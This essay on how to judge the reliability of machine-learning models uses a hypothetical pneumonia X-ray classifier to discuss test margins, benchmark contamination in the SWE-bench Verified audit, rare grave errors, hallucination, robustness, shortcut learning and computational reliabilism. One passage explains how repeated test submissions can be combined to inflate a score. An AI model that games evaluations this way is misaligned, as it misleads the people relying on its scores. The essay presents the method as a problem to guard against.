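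Their own solution starts from the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but this doesn't imply that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate functions, and the user makes a local assumption by choosing the candidates. We can only require such an algorithm to do as well as possible with those candidates. Learning theory can show that choosing the best-fitting candidate meets this standard and that choosing the worst-fitting one doesn't.

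The X-ray developers could make an assumption of this kind by cropping every image to the lungs before training, since no function of a cropped image can use a marker in the corner. A radiologist can advise them on whether to crop, which learning theory can't settle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that local assumptions also need support, and that the chain of support may never end. Still, a hospital can check a local assumption by having someone inspect the scanners, and there is no comparable way to check the uniformity of nature.

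### Reused tests, leaked answers and faulty marking

Hoeffding's inequality also applies only if nobody used the test images to shape the classifier. Developers break this condition whenever they look at a score, adjust the classifier and test it again. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman and Hardt (2019) state that someone who learns the scores of k classifiers on n test cases, choosing each in light of the earlier scores, can build a yes-or-no classifier whose score exceeds its accuracy on new cases by an amount proportional to √(k/n). One way to do this is to submit classifiers that answer at random, keep those that score above 50%, and take their majority vote. The combined classifier scores well on the test images even though it is no better than chance at detecting pneumonia.

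Few people cheat this thoroughly, and ordinary reuse of test data seems to have done surprisingly little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. During each competition, entrants could test their models repeatedly on one set of cases. The organizers used a second set only once, for the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted the first set, their results should have been worse on the second, but the comparison gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

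*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the rankings of models held up even though developers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep them locked away. Rankings on ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, even carried over to ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as different from it as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Rankings are enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two designs is better, but a hospital needs the accuracy figure itself, because the best classifier on the market may still be wrong too often to use.

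Language models have made testing harder because developers train them on text from the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. A model may therefore have already seen the questions, a problem called contamination. Contamination can distort rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may have had more practice on the test. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recommend giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. This evens out the preparation but doesn't show how a model would have done without it.

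SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented example, consists of 500 programming problems, each from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass automatic tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI made the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems for faults. For the next year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted their models' scores on it.

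OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description, as when a description covers one bug and the tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other kinds of serious faults.

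The auditors chose problems that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The research organization Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

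Some models had already seen benchmark problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. The auditors then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns for each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the audit shows that contamination occurred but not how many points it added. The results also call for some caution because OpenAI competes on this benchmark, though it printed several examples in full.

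Faulty tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, so a score could be about right by accident. Hoeffding's margin for 500 problems is 6.1 points, and it accounts for neither fault. Adding problems from the same source would narrow the margin but leave both faults in place.

Hospital test data can also contain wrong labels, because people assign them. If radiologists had mislabeled a random 5% of the test images, a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of patients would score only 86% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%). A less accurate classifier that had learned the radiologists' mistakes along with their skill might well score higher.

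### Errors too rare to show up in a test

A score gives every error the same weight, but sending home a patient with obvious, severe pneumonia is much worse than missing a faint shadow in one lung. Suppose none of L's 100 errors on the 1,000 test cases was grave in this sense. At 95% confidence, the rate of grave errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the chance of seeing none in 1,000 random cases at a rate p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At that rate, a group of hospitals using L on 100,000 patients could expect about 300 grave errors.

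Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism in a 2020 talk, which Durán quotes and answers. The objection is that some errors, which Humphreys calls statistically insignificant but serious, are too rare to change an algorithm's success rate but so bad that they undo the claim that it is reliable. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program with an excellent record that one day identifies the wrong person as a crime suspect. A reliabilist who looks only at frequencies has no reason to change her mind about the program. Humphreys thinks she should, because errors can be serious enough to "undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about".

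Durán agrees that this is a real challenge, but replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator, meaning a method, metric or practice that counts in favor of an algorithm's reliability, is inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator works only in certain conditions, such as a good record at recognizing faces from before people wore masks in the pandemic. An incorrect indicator never supported the claim of reliability. For example, researchers reported that a network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy, though they had built no account of crime into it. Durán's example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, software that wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked how the system handled such cases.

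Durán proposes a different remedy for each diagnosis. When conditions have changed, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the algorithm. When a better indicator shows that the old one was wrong, they have to revise their judgment. When an indicator was missing, the relevant community should debate the output and may overrule earlier verdicts, for instance after checking Kathryn's medical history. Durán also accepts that some errors are random, which he calls epistemic bad luck and doesn't count against the algorithm. He would identify them by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

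The rerun is of limited use for telling which errors are systematic. L always gives the same output for the same image, so all its errors recur, even trivial ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a serious error may not recur. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in fifty, a second run will probably be fine, even though that one-in-fifty chance is part of the model's tendency. Durán claims only that a repeated error is systematic, but people will be tempted to conclude that an unrepeated one was bad luck.

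A reviewer pointed out to Durán that some failures can't be rerun, such as that of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and tried to store a velocity that was too large to fit in 16 bits. Durán answers that this case belongs under incorrect indicators. It may be simpler to deny that the error was statistically insignificant. Ariane 5 flew a different course from Ariane 4, and the software would presumably have failed every time the rocket flew it. The error looks rare only if we count the Ariane 4 flights. The same is true of masked faces, where the record came from one distribution and the errors from another.

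Durán's diagnosis is also too easy to make after the fact. Once an error has happened, somebody can always describe an indicator that would have caught it, just as pets' prescriptions are very easy to think of after hearing about Kathryn. Another reviewer noted that faulty indicators can cause ordinary errors too, and Durán agrees in principle, so the diagnosis doesn't distinguish serious errors from ordinary ones. He leaves it to the relevant community to recognize the serious ones. His conditions are sensible advice for responding to a grave error, but they don't help a hospital estimate beforehand how many to expect.

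Durán is more convincing when he doubts that one grave error should always end our trust in a system. The company BenevolentAI used its system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug proved effective, but it also makes patients more susceptible to some other viruses, which is dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would still call the system reliable for everyone else. One grave error in 100,000 uses would also be a far better record than we could infer from L's clean test, and a rule that one such error is enough to end trust would disqualify many excellent doctors.

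Humphreys's objection is right only in that a single success rate leaves out something people need to know. A reliabilist can easily accept this by stating a separate rate for grave errors, since that rate is also a frequency.

### How the cost of an error changes the evidence required

Somebody has to decide which errors are serious. Durán says that moral or political characteristics do not necessarily define them. But his examples include a destroyed rocket, an innocent suspect and a patient flagged as a drug user, and it is hard to see what makes these errors serious apart from the harm they did to people and property.

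If so, whether a model is reliable enough depends partly on how serious its errors are. Philosophers of science discuss this as inductive risk. Anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, so they should require more evidence when the consequences of being wrong are worse. Grote and colleagues report a similar idea from Freiesleben and Grote, who hold that how much accuracy a model can acceptably lose between training and use depends on how serious errors are in its field.

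The number of cases a hospital must test without a single grave error, at 95% confidence, rises quickly as the tolerable rate falls:

| Highest tolerable rate of grave errors | Cases needed without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The evidence in the first row could be enough to approve a program that sorts the hospital's mail, but the evidence in the last row may not be enough for a classifier that sends patients home unseen. The confidence level is also a choice. At 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, L's error-free test on 1,000 images rules out only error rates above 0.7%.

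Demanding more evidence can also harm patients. Suppose the doctors on night duty miss one pneumonia in five and L misses one in ten. While the hospital waits for its 300,000 cases, it misses ten more of every hundred patients with the disease than it would with L. Waiting may still be better if L's misses are much more serious than the doctors', but the hospital can't tell without examining the doctors' errors as well as L's.

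Testers can't count grave errors until someone has told them which errors are grave, and a doctor, an insurer and a patient may give different answers. The testers can then report the score, the margin and the number of grave errors, and the people who bear the consequences can decide what to accept. This is a good division of labor, but it doesn't keep such judgments out of the testing.

### Hallucination in generative models

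Errors by M and L are at least clearly defined, because each output is one of two labels. A generative model's image or molecule can be mostly right but contain one harmful invented detail. Rathkopf mentions generative models in medical imaging that added a line like a fracture to an unbroken bone. People call such errors hallucinations, and he defines them for scientific uses by three conditions. First, the output misrepresents its target when read in the standard way for outputs of that kind. Second, the misrepresentation is unintended, unlike the deliberate simplifications in scientists' models. Third, it comes from the model's generating activity rather than from its training data or input, so a model that repeats a mislabeled example has made an error but hasn't hallucinated.

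Rathkopf argues that no amount of training will eliminate hallucinations. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids, and no realistic training set contains enough information to determine which outputs are real possibilities. A generative model has to go beyond its examples, so it will sometimes make mistakes. Real data also often fall into separate clusters, and a model that blends neighboring clusters can produce things that belong to neither, such as a hand with six fingers.

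These arguments make it very plausible that some hallucinations will remain, but we can't tell from them how many. AlphaFold 3's developers made it invent fewer protein structures by training it partly on another model's predictions, which showed unstructured stretches as loose loops. We still need testing to find out whether the remaining rate is one in ten or one in a million.

Which outputs a test counts as hallucinations depends on how the term is defined. Aithal and colleagues, whose work Rathkopf discusses, define a hallucination as an output that would be very improbable in the distribution of real data. They detect such outputs by measuring how much the model's prediction fluctuates during generation, and report that discarding the unstable outputs removes 95% of hallucinations. They could check this because they had made the data themselves. Rathkopf objects that in science an output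 unlike anything in the data might be a discovery, and their filter would discard it. He would instead compare outputs with the thing they represent. This is the right standard, but it is harder to apply because it requires experiments or established knowledge of the subject, and both are scarce at the frontier of research.

In some uses hallucinations do little harm even when nobody finds them. Rathkopf's example is SEEDS, a weather model that starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512. Each is a complete map of the world's weather. The developers concede that a single map may be physically impossible, for instance because its temperatures don't fit its air pressures. But forecasters use the whole collection to estimate probabilities, and the developers tested those probabilities against past weather data they had held back. Rathkopf concludes that a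 few bad maps hardly matter, as long as they aren't too common and don't all go wrong in the same way.

That seems right for ordinary rain. It is less reassuring for rare events such as cyclones, and forecasters generate so many maps largely to estimate the chances of rare events with little computing. If a cyclone has a 1% chance of striking, about five of the 512 maps should show it. Five more maps with an invented cyclone would double the estimate, and testers would need a long record of past weather to notice the error, because real cyclones are rare.

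## Checking whether performance holds when conditions change

Hoeffding's inequality applies only while new patients' images come from the same distribution as the test images. That distribution can change when a hospital replaces scanners, opens new wards or changes its criteria for ordering X-rays. A committee with a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy still has to ask how accurate it would remain after such changes.

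### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Engineers call a model robust if it keeps performing well when something changes, but they often don't say what may change or how well the model has to keep performing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness by four things. The target is what has to stay stable, usually the model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes, such as the mix of patients. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target is robust if

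d(T, T after do(V = v)) ≤ α, for every v in the domain

Here T is the target, V is the modifier, α is the tolerance, and d measures the difference between two values of the target. The "do" comes from the theory of causation and means setting V to the value v. It is enough that the target would stay within the tolerance if someone did this, so nobody has to actually do it.

Let q be the share of images on which the marker and the disease go together. M's accuracy equals q, which is 90% at the first hospital. If the committee tolerates a change of 5 points, M is robust only for values of q between 85% and 95%. Taken literally, the definition also counts it as a failure if q rises to 100% and M stops making mistakes, so the committee should pick a d that ignores improvements. L is right 90% of the time whatever q is.

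Freiesleben and Grote let the user choose the domain and the tolerance. They would accept a larger loss of accuracy in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers than in a tool for doctors. They see little sense in asking for robustness to every change, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every model does badly on some distribution. Robustness is relative to a model's starting performance, so a coin toss that is right 50% of the time is perfectly robust. They therefore think robustness is worth assessing only for models that already do well under training conditions.

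Every value in the domain counts equally, however unlikely. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 95% chance that the staff's habits stay the same and a 5% chance that they change so much that q falls to 50%. M's expected accuracy is then 88% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%), only two points below L's. But M isn't robust over both possibilities, because its accuracy falls 40 points in one of them. Freiesleben and Grote consider probability-weighted estimates a useful complement to robustness, but point out that people often lack the information to assign the probabilities.

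### Four ways for performance to fail

Distributions often shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that, during training, matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. A field study in Thailand found that it couldn't grade many of the pictures from clinics there, because the lighting was poor. Distributions can also shift just because time passes. Loss of smell was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a weaker one by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated several times.

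Even L has trouble with one common natural shift. Suppose it moves from the test set, where half the patients have pneumonia, to a screening program where 1% do. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill and L catches 90 of them, but it also raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people. Its accuracy is still 90%, but only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are right. L is therefore robust to this shift if the target is accuracy, but not at all robust if the target is the share of its alarms that are right, which is probably what matters to the doctor who has to follow them up.

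Using a model can change the data distribution, which researchers call performativity. In one of Freiesleben and Grote's examples, a hospital uses a COVID model to help decide whom to treat first. People who distrust algorithms start going elsewhere, so the hospital then uses the model on a different population from the one in the training data. M could easily become less accurate in this way. If the staff came to rely on M and stopped sending sicker patients to one scanner, the marker would no longer be correlated with the disease, and M's accuracy would drop to 50%. No test on stored images could reveal this, because the images date from before anyone used M. Developers usually respond by retraining the model, but using the new version can shift the distribution again. Researchers have found equilibria where a model does well and causes no further shift, though only under very demanding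 conditions.

Models learn shortcuts because training favors any feature that predicts the label. Freiesleben and Grote compare this to students who learn simple rules to get through an exam. They imagine training data in which most COVID patients are women, so a model treats pelvis shape as a sign of the disease. They discuss shortcuts mainly as a result of unrepresentative samples. That explanation fits the example if the wider population has no such imbalance, but it doesn't fit M, because the marker is correlated with pneumonia among all the first hospital's patients. A million more images from there would therefore leave M's score at about 90%.

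Someone may also manipulate the inputs on purpose. Changes to an image that no human would notice can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The most common interpretation is that models learn patterns that really do predict the label but that humans can't perceive, so altering those patterns changes the output while the picture looks the same. Existing defenses tend to work only against certain attacks and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The domain here is the set of alterations an adversary could make, and average performance over it is of little use because an adversary will pick the most damaging alteration.

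### M and L at a second hospital

Suppose a second hospital's scanners put the marker on half of all images, whether or not the patient is ill. The hospital tests both classifiers on 1,000 images, half of them from patients with pneumonia.

| Images at the second hospital | Number | M right | L right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 250 | 0 | 225 |
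| Healthy, marker | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| Healthy, no marker | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

M now does no better than a coin toss. The first hospital could have predicted this from its own images by sorting them into the same four groups and giving each group equal weight. M's success rates there were 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 50%. Two of the groups held only 50 images, so the margin of error for each was about 19 points, much smaller than the gap between M's 0% and L's 90%. A more direct test would be to add the marker to images that lack it and erase it from those that have it. This would change M's answer every time but never change L's.

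Both of these tests require someone to suspect the marker. Testing M at the second hospital doesn't, since M's score would fall to 50% even if nobody there had noticed a marker. But this works only because the second hospital uses the marker differently. If its staff also sent sicker patients to a scanner that printed one, M could score 90% there too. So whoever chooses the second hospital needs some idea of how it should differ from the first, such as in its equipment or how it assigns patients to scanners.

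Grote and colleagues observe that people seldom know enough about causes in a field to separate spurious relationships from meaningful ones. Outside the textbook cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a feature threatens robustness or supports it. They describe telling these apart as a process of trial and error that draws on outside data, knowledge of the field and explanations of the model.

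### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks across hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and set other images aside for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

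| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

All five outside scores are lower, three of them significantly. The two drops that were not significant were on the Indiana images, for the networks trained on a single source. Only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 images showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

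The 0.931 is the most suspicious result, even though it looks like the best. The same network got 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so a network can rank the pooled images quite well just by recognizing where each one came from. A rule that used only the hospital got 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, a real counterpart of M's marker.

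To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and trained a network on each. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied. With 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The five networks' ranking at Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at the two training hospitals, so a committee that relied on the internal scores would have bought the network that did worst at Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because so few patients there were ill.

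Covering the token would not have been enough to hide an image's source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Cropping the images to the lungs would defeat M, but in real images it might leave other traces of the hospital, such as differences in compression.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored those scanners' images with the colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

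Some shortcuts could work at every hospital, so comparing hospitals would not reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube shows up on the X-ray. A network that detects tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet. A doctor might discover this fault by asking whether the X-rays were taken before or after treatment.

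Part of the drop the study found between hospitals may come from the labels, because Mount Sinai's counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The networks were small by current standards, with about 7 million adjustable numbers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's models read X-rays. But a larger network trained on the same pooled images could also raise its score by identifying the hospital.

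### Underspecification

M and L could even come from the same training program. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same images can produce different functions. If both functions fit the images equally well, the data don't determine which one the developers get. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification and showed that models from training runs with equal test scores can behave differently when conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote mention the closely related Rashomon effect, in which many different settings of a model's numbers give similar performance.

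Shortcuts that result from underspecification can be easier to fix than others. At the first hospital, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy using either the marker or the lungs, so developers who ran the training ten times might get some classifiers like M and some like L. They could sort the test images by marker and diagnosis to identify the classifiers like L, then discard the rest. If the marker instead matched the disease on 95% of the images, M would fit better than L, and all ten runs might produce classifiers like M. This is closer to what happened in Zech and colleagues' unbalanced groups, where identifying the hospital raised the score. Developers whose runs all produce classifiers like M need to change the data or the training method.

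In both situations, a test at another hospital is evidence only about the trained model that was tested. A model from a second run of the same training program needs its own test, even if it scores the same at the first hospital.

### Whether a reliable model gives knowledge

Suppose M never leaves the first hospital and stays right nine times in ten. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model can be this reliable without putting anyone in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He compares its users to someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and justified because clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time. In another of his cases, a bus has caused a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Blue Bus is probably responsible, but a court shouldn't hold it liable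 on that evidence alone. Some classifiers provide this kind of evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time, even though its outputs don't depend on any patient's health.

Vandenburgh takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry. He also accepts the view that people should believe only what they know. It follows that nobody should trust a model that can't give them knowledge, however reliable it is.

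He uses the safety condition to decide when a model gives knowledge. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby possible worlds where the person still holds it. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is nearby if it is similar to what actually happened. For a model, the relevant worlds are the similar situations in which it gives the same output. Comparing pixels is a poor way to find these situations. If a patient stands a few centimeters to the left, many pixels change but little else does. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of an ill patient's, the two images would match perfectly even though the situations were very different.

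Vandenburgh's method for detecting shortcuts is to hold the background fixed and change the thing the model should detect. If a model recognizes a gull on water, a tester can put a warbler on the same water and see whether the answer is still "gull". A model may pass such tests even though it uses irrelevant features. He describes a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. An accurate explanation of the model would include y, but the model answers correctly whether y is 0 or 1.

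For an ill patient at the first hospital whose image has the marker, M correctly outputs "pneumonia". If a tester keeps the marker but swaps in healthy lungs, M still outputs "pneumonia", so its original output was unsafe on this test. L would correctly output "healthy" for nine out of ten such swaps.

That seems the right verdict on M, but it isn't clear that the swapped case is nearby. The patient probably went to the scanner with the marker because she looked ill. If she had been healthy, the staff would probably have sent her to the other scanner, and M would have answered "healthy". Vandenburgh concedes that animals and their backgrounds aren't independent either. He treats them as independent partly because people can change each separately. This is also true of markers and lungs, but what someone could do to an image with editing software isn't obviously a guide to what could easily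 have happened to this patient.

He also suggests a more statistical reading, on which a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough given the model's output. This reading works well for a model that mistakes SARS for COVID. The model can give knowledge where SARS is rare, but not in a hospital full of SARS patients, where even its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong. However, the reading doesn't distinguish M from L. At the first hospital, 50 of each classifier's 500 "pneumonia" labels are false alarms, so a "pneumonia" label from either has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 10% is enough to make an error a nearby possibility, neither classifier gives knowledge, though doctors can still treat L's output as one piece of evidence among several.

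So M clearly fails the safety condition at the first hospital only if we already count the swapped image as a nearby case. A simpler objection is that a doctor could learn as much by asking a nurse which patients look ill.

### Safety and statistical practice

Grote and colleagues ask, more generally, whether conditions on knowledge like Vandenburgh's fit the best practice in statistics. They cite the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, who has written about closure, the principle that people who know one thing, and know that it entails another, also know the other. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Mayo-Wilson says that failures of closure seem rare in science but that theories of knowledge widely endorsed by scientists lead to them. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson give an example in *Evidence in Classical Statistics*. Naive use of standard statistical tests can commit a researcher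 to saying that the data are evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but not evidence that smoking causes some disease.

Something similar could happen with classifiers. Suppose a hospital tests one network for detecting pneumonia and another for detecting lung disease of any kind, and only the first passes. A doctor who judged each network's output by that network's test could then believe that her patient has pneumonia but not that the patient has a lung disease.

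It's unclear how far this problem affects safety. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson draw their main parallel between statistical power and sensitivity, an older condition on knowledge. Power is the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when a given alternative is true. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, safety is better than sensitivity partly because it preserves closure, though other philosophers deny that it does.

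Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson are not hostile to conditions of this kind either. They find that classical statistics and these theories of knowledge have much in common, since both take into account what would have happened if things had been different. Both have also run into the same difficulty. Suppose an urn holds either 1 ruby, 50 scarlet and 49 black balls, or no ruby, 49 scarlet and 51 black. A tester draws one ball and concludes that the urn is of the first kind unless the ball is black. This rule is poor because it gives the wrong answer 49% of the time when the urn is of the second kind. But if the ball is ruby, the tester can be certain that the urn is of the first kind.

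Some philosophers have responded by asking whether the person would have held the belief on the same basis if it had been false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos made a similar change in statistics by measuring how severely the data actually observed have tested a hypothesis. A doctor using L has a similar reason to look at the particular case. L's 90% is a rate for the whole procedure, and its answer may deserve more than 90% confidence for an unusually clear X-ray, or much less for a blurred one.

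## Judging reliability without looking inside the model

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients, try it at a second hospital and ask who built it, without finding out how it works. Computational reliabilism holds that such evidence can be enough to justify belief in the classifier's outputs. The view began as an account of computer simulations, and some of its difficulties date from then.

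### Origins in computer simulation

A computer simulation works out the consequences of a set of equations or rules step by step, for instance to predict how flu will spread. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the fact that nobody can check all the steps. They treat a computation as a long argument for its result, which a person can survey only if it is finite and she can check it in a finite time. An engineer who knows her processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but doing this for most scientific simulations would take far too long. If people had to survey a whole computation before believing its result, scientists would have no right to believe most of their simulations.

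Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting Goldman's process reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's comparison with a reliable espresso machine, which a drinker can trust without knowing what happens inside it. If the machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

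People who rely on a machine need some way to tell whether it is reliable. For simulations, "Grounds for Trust" lists four sources of evidence. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models agree on a result. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other assumed that people within each area mixed evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, so the timing probably doesn't depend on the simplifications in either. They agreed less well on its size, which was 5% to 10% larger in the simulation with even mixing. The third source is the track record of the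 techniques used in the simulation, and the fourth is the knowledge of experts, who choose its assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible.

### Three types of indicator

In *Beyond transparency* (Springer, final version 2026), Durán extends the view to algorithms in general. He argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. By "true" he means adequate for the purpose at hand. To make an algorithm reliable, developers have to specify, code and maintain it using reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types.

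Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, and how developers collect data, choose a design and handle errors. BenevolentAI, the system that proposed baricitinib for COVID-19, uses a search method with a long record of finding paths through large networks of facts, which counts in the system's favor. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, did badly on the same kind of indicator. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

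The indicators of scientific practice concern how well an algorithm incorporates what experts in the field know. BenevolentAI works with a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. The map shows, for example, that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the COVID-19 virus get into cells. Durán imagines a second version, BenevolentAI*, that proposes a drug from patterns in data alone. He calls this "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks researchers shouldn't believe the proposal until they have compared it with what they know about COVID-19 and clinical trials have supported it. Expertise can also be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgment of local doctors.

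The third type is social scrutiny, which includes debate, replication and testing by people other than the developers. Other researchers pointed out baricitinib's danger to patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and the debate helped settle which patients the proposal was sound for.

Durán says that all these indicators confer reliability, but some only reveal it. Careful data collection can make a model better, while a successful replication gives people a reason to trust the model without changing it. By his own definition, an algorithm is reliable because it tends to produce true outputs, so debate and replication can be evidence of reliability but can't constitute it.

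### The case against transparency

Durán contrasts his view with justification by transparency. On that approach, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm produced it and the person has reason to think this account is correct.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't solve the problem of opacity in medicine. To make an algorithm A transparent, developers usually build a second algorithm, P, which identifies the variables behind A's outputs and displays them in a heat map or a decision tree. A doctor who looks at the heat map can't see how P produced it, and P may have left out something important. P is therefore opaque to her too, and she would need a further account of it.

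This argument proves less than they suggest. Under computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing the outputs of a reliable algorithm even if they can't survey it. P is also an algorithm, so if testing can justify a doctor in believing A's diagnoses, it should also be able to justify her in believing P's heat maps.

Durán and Jongsma also recommend transparency as a reliability indicator, calling it "necessary, although not sufficient". Taken literally, this contradicts their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. They probably mean that transparency helps, and they leave the details of combining it with computational reliabilism for another occasion.

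### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example is a set of face classifiers built by the computer scientists Wu and Zhang. Their *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) includes the original paper. Wu and Zhang collected ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, labeling 730 as criminals and 1,126 as non-criminals, and trained four kinds of classifier. To test each one, they split the photos into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The best classifier, a neural network, was right on 89.51% of the photos and had an AUC of 0.954.

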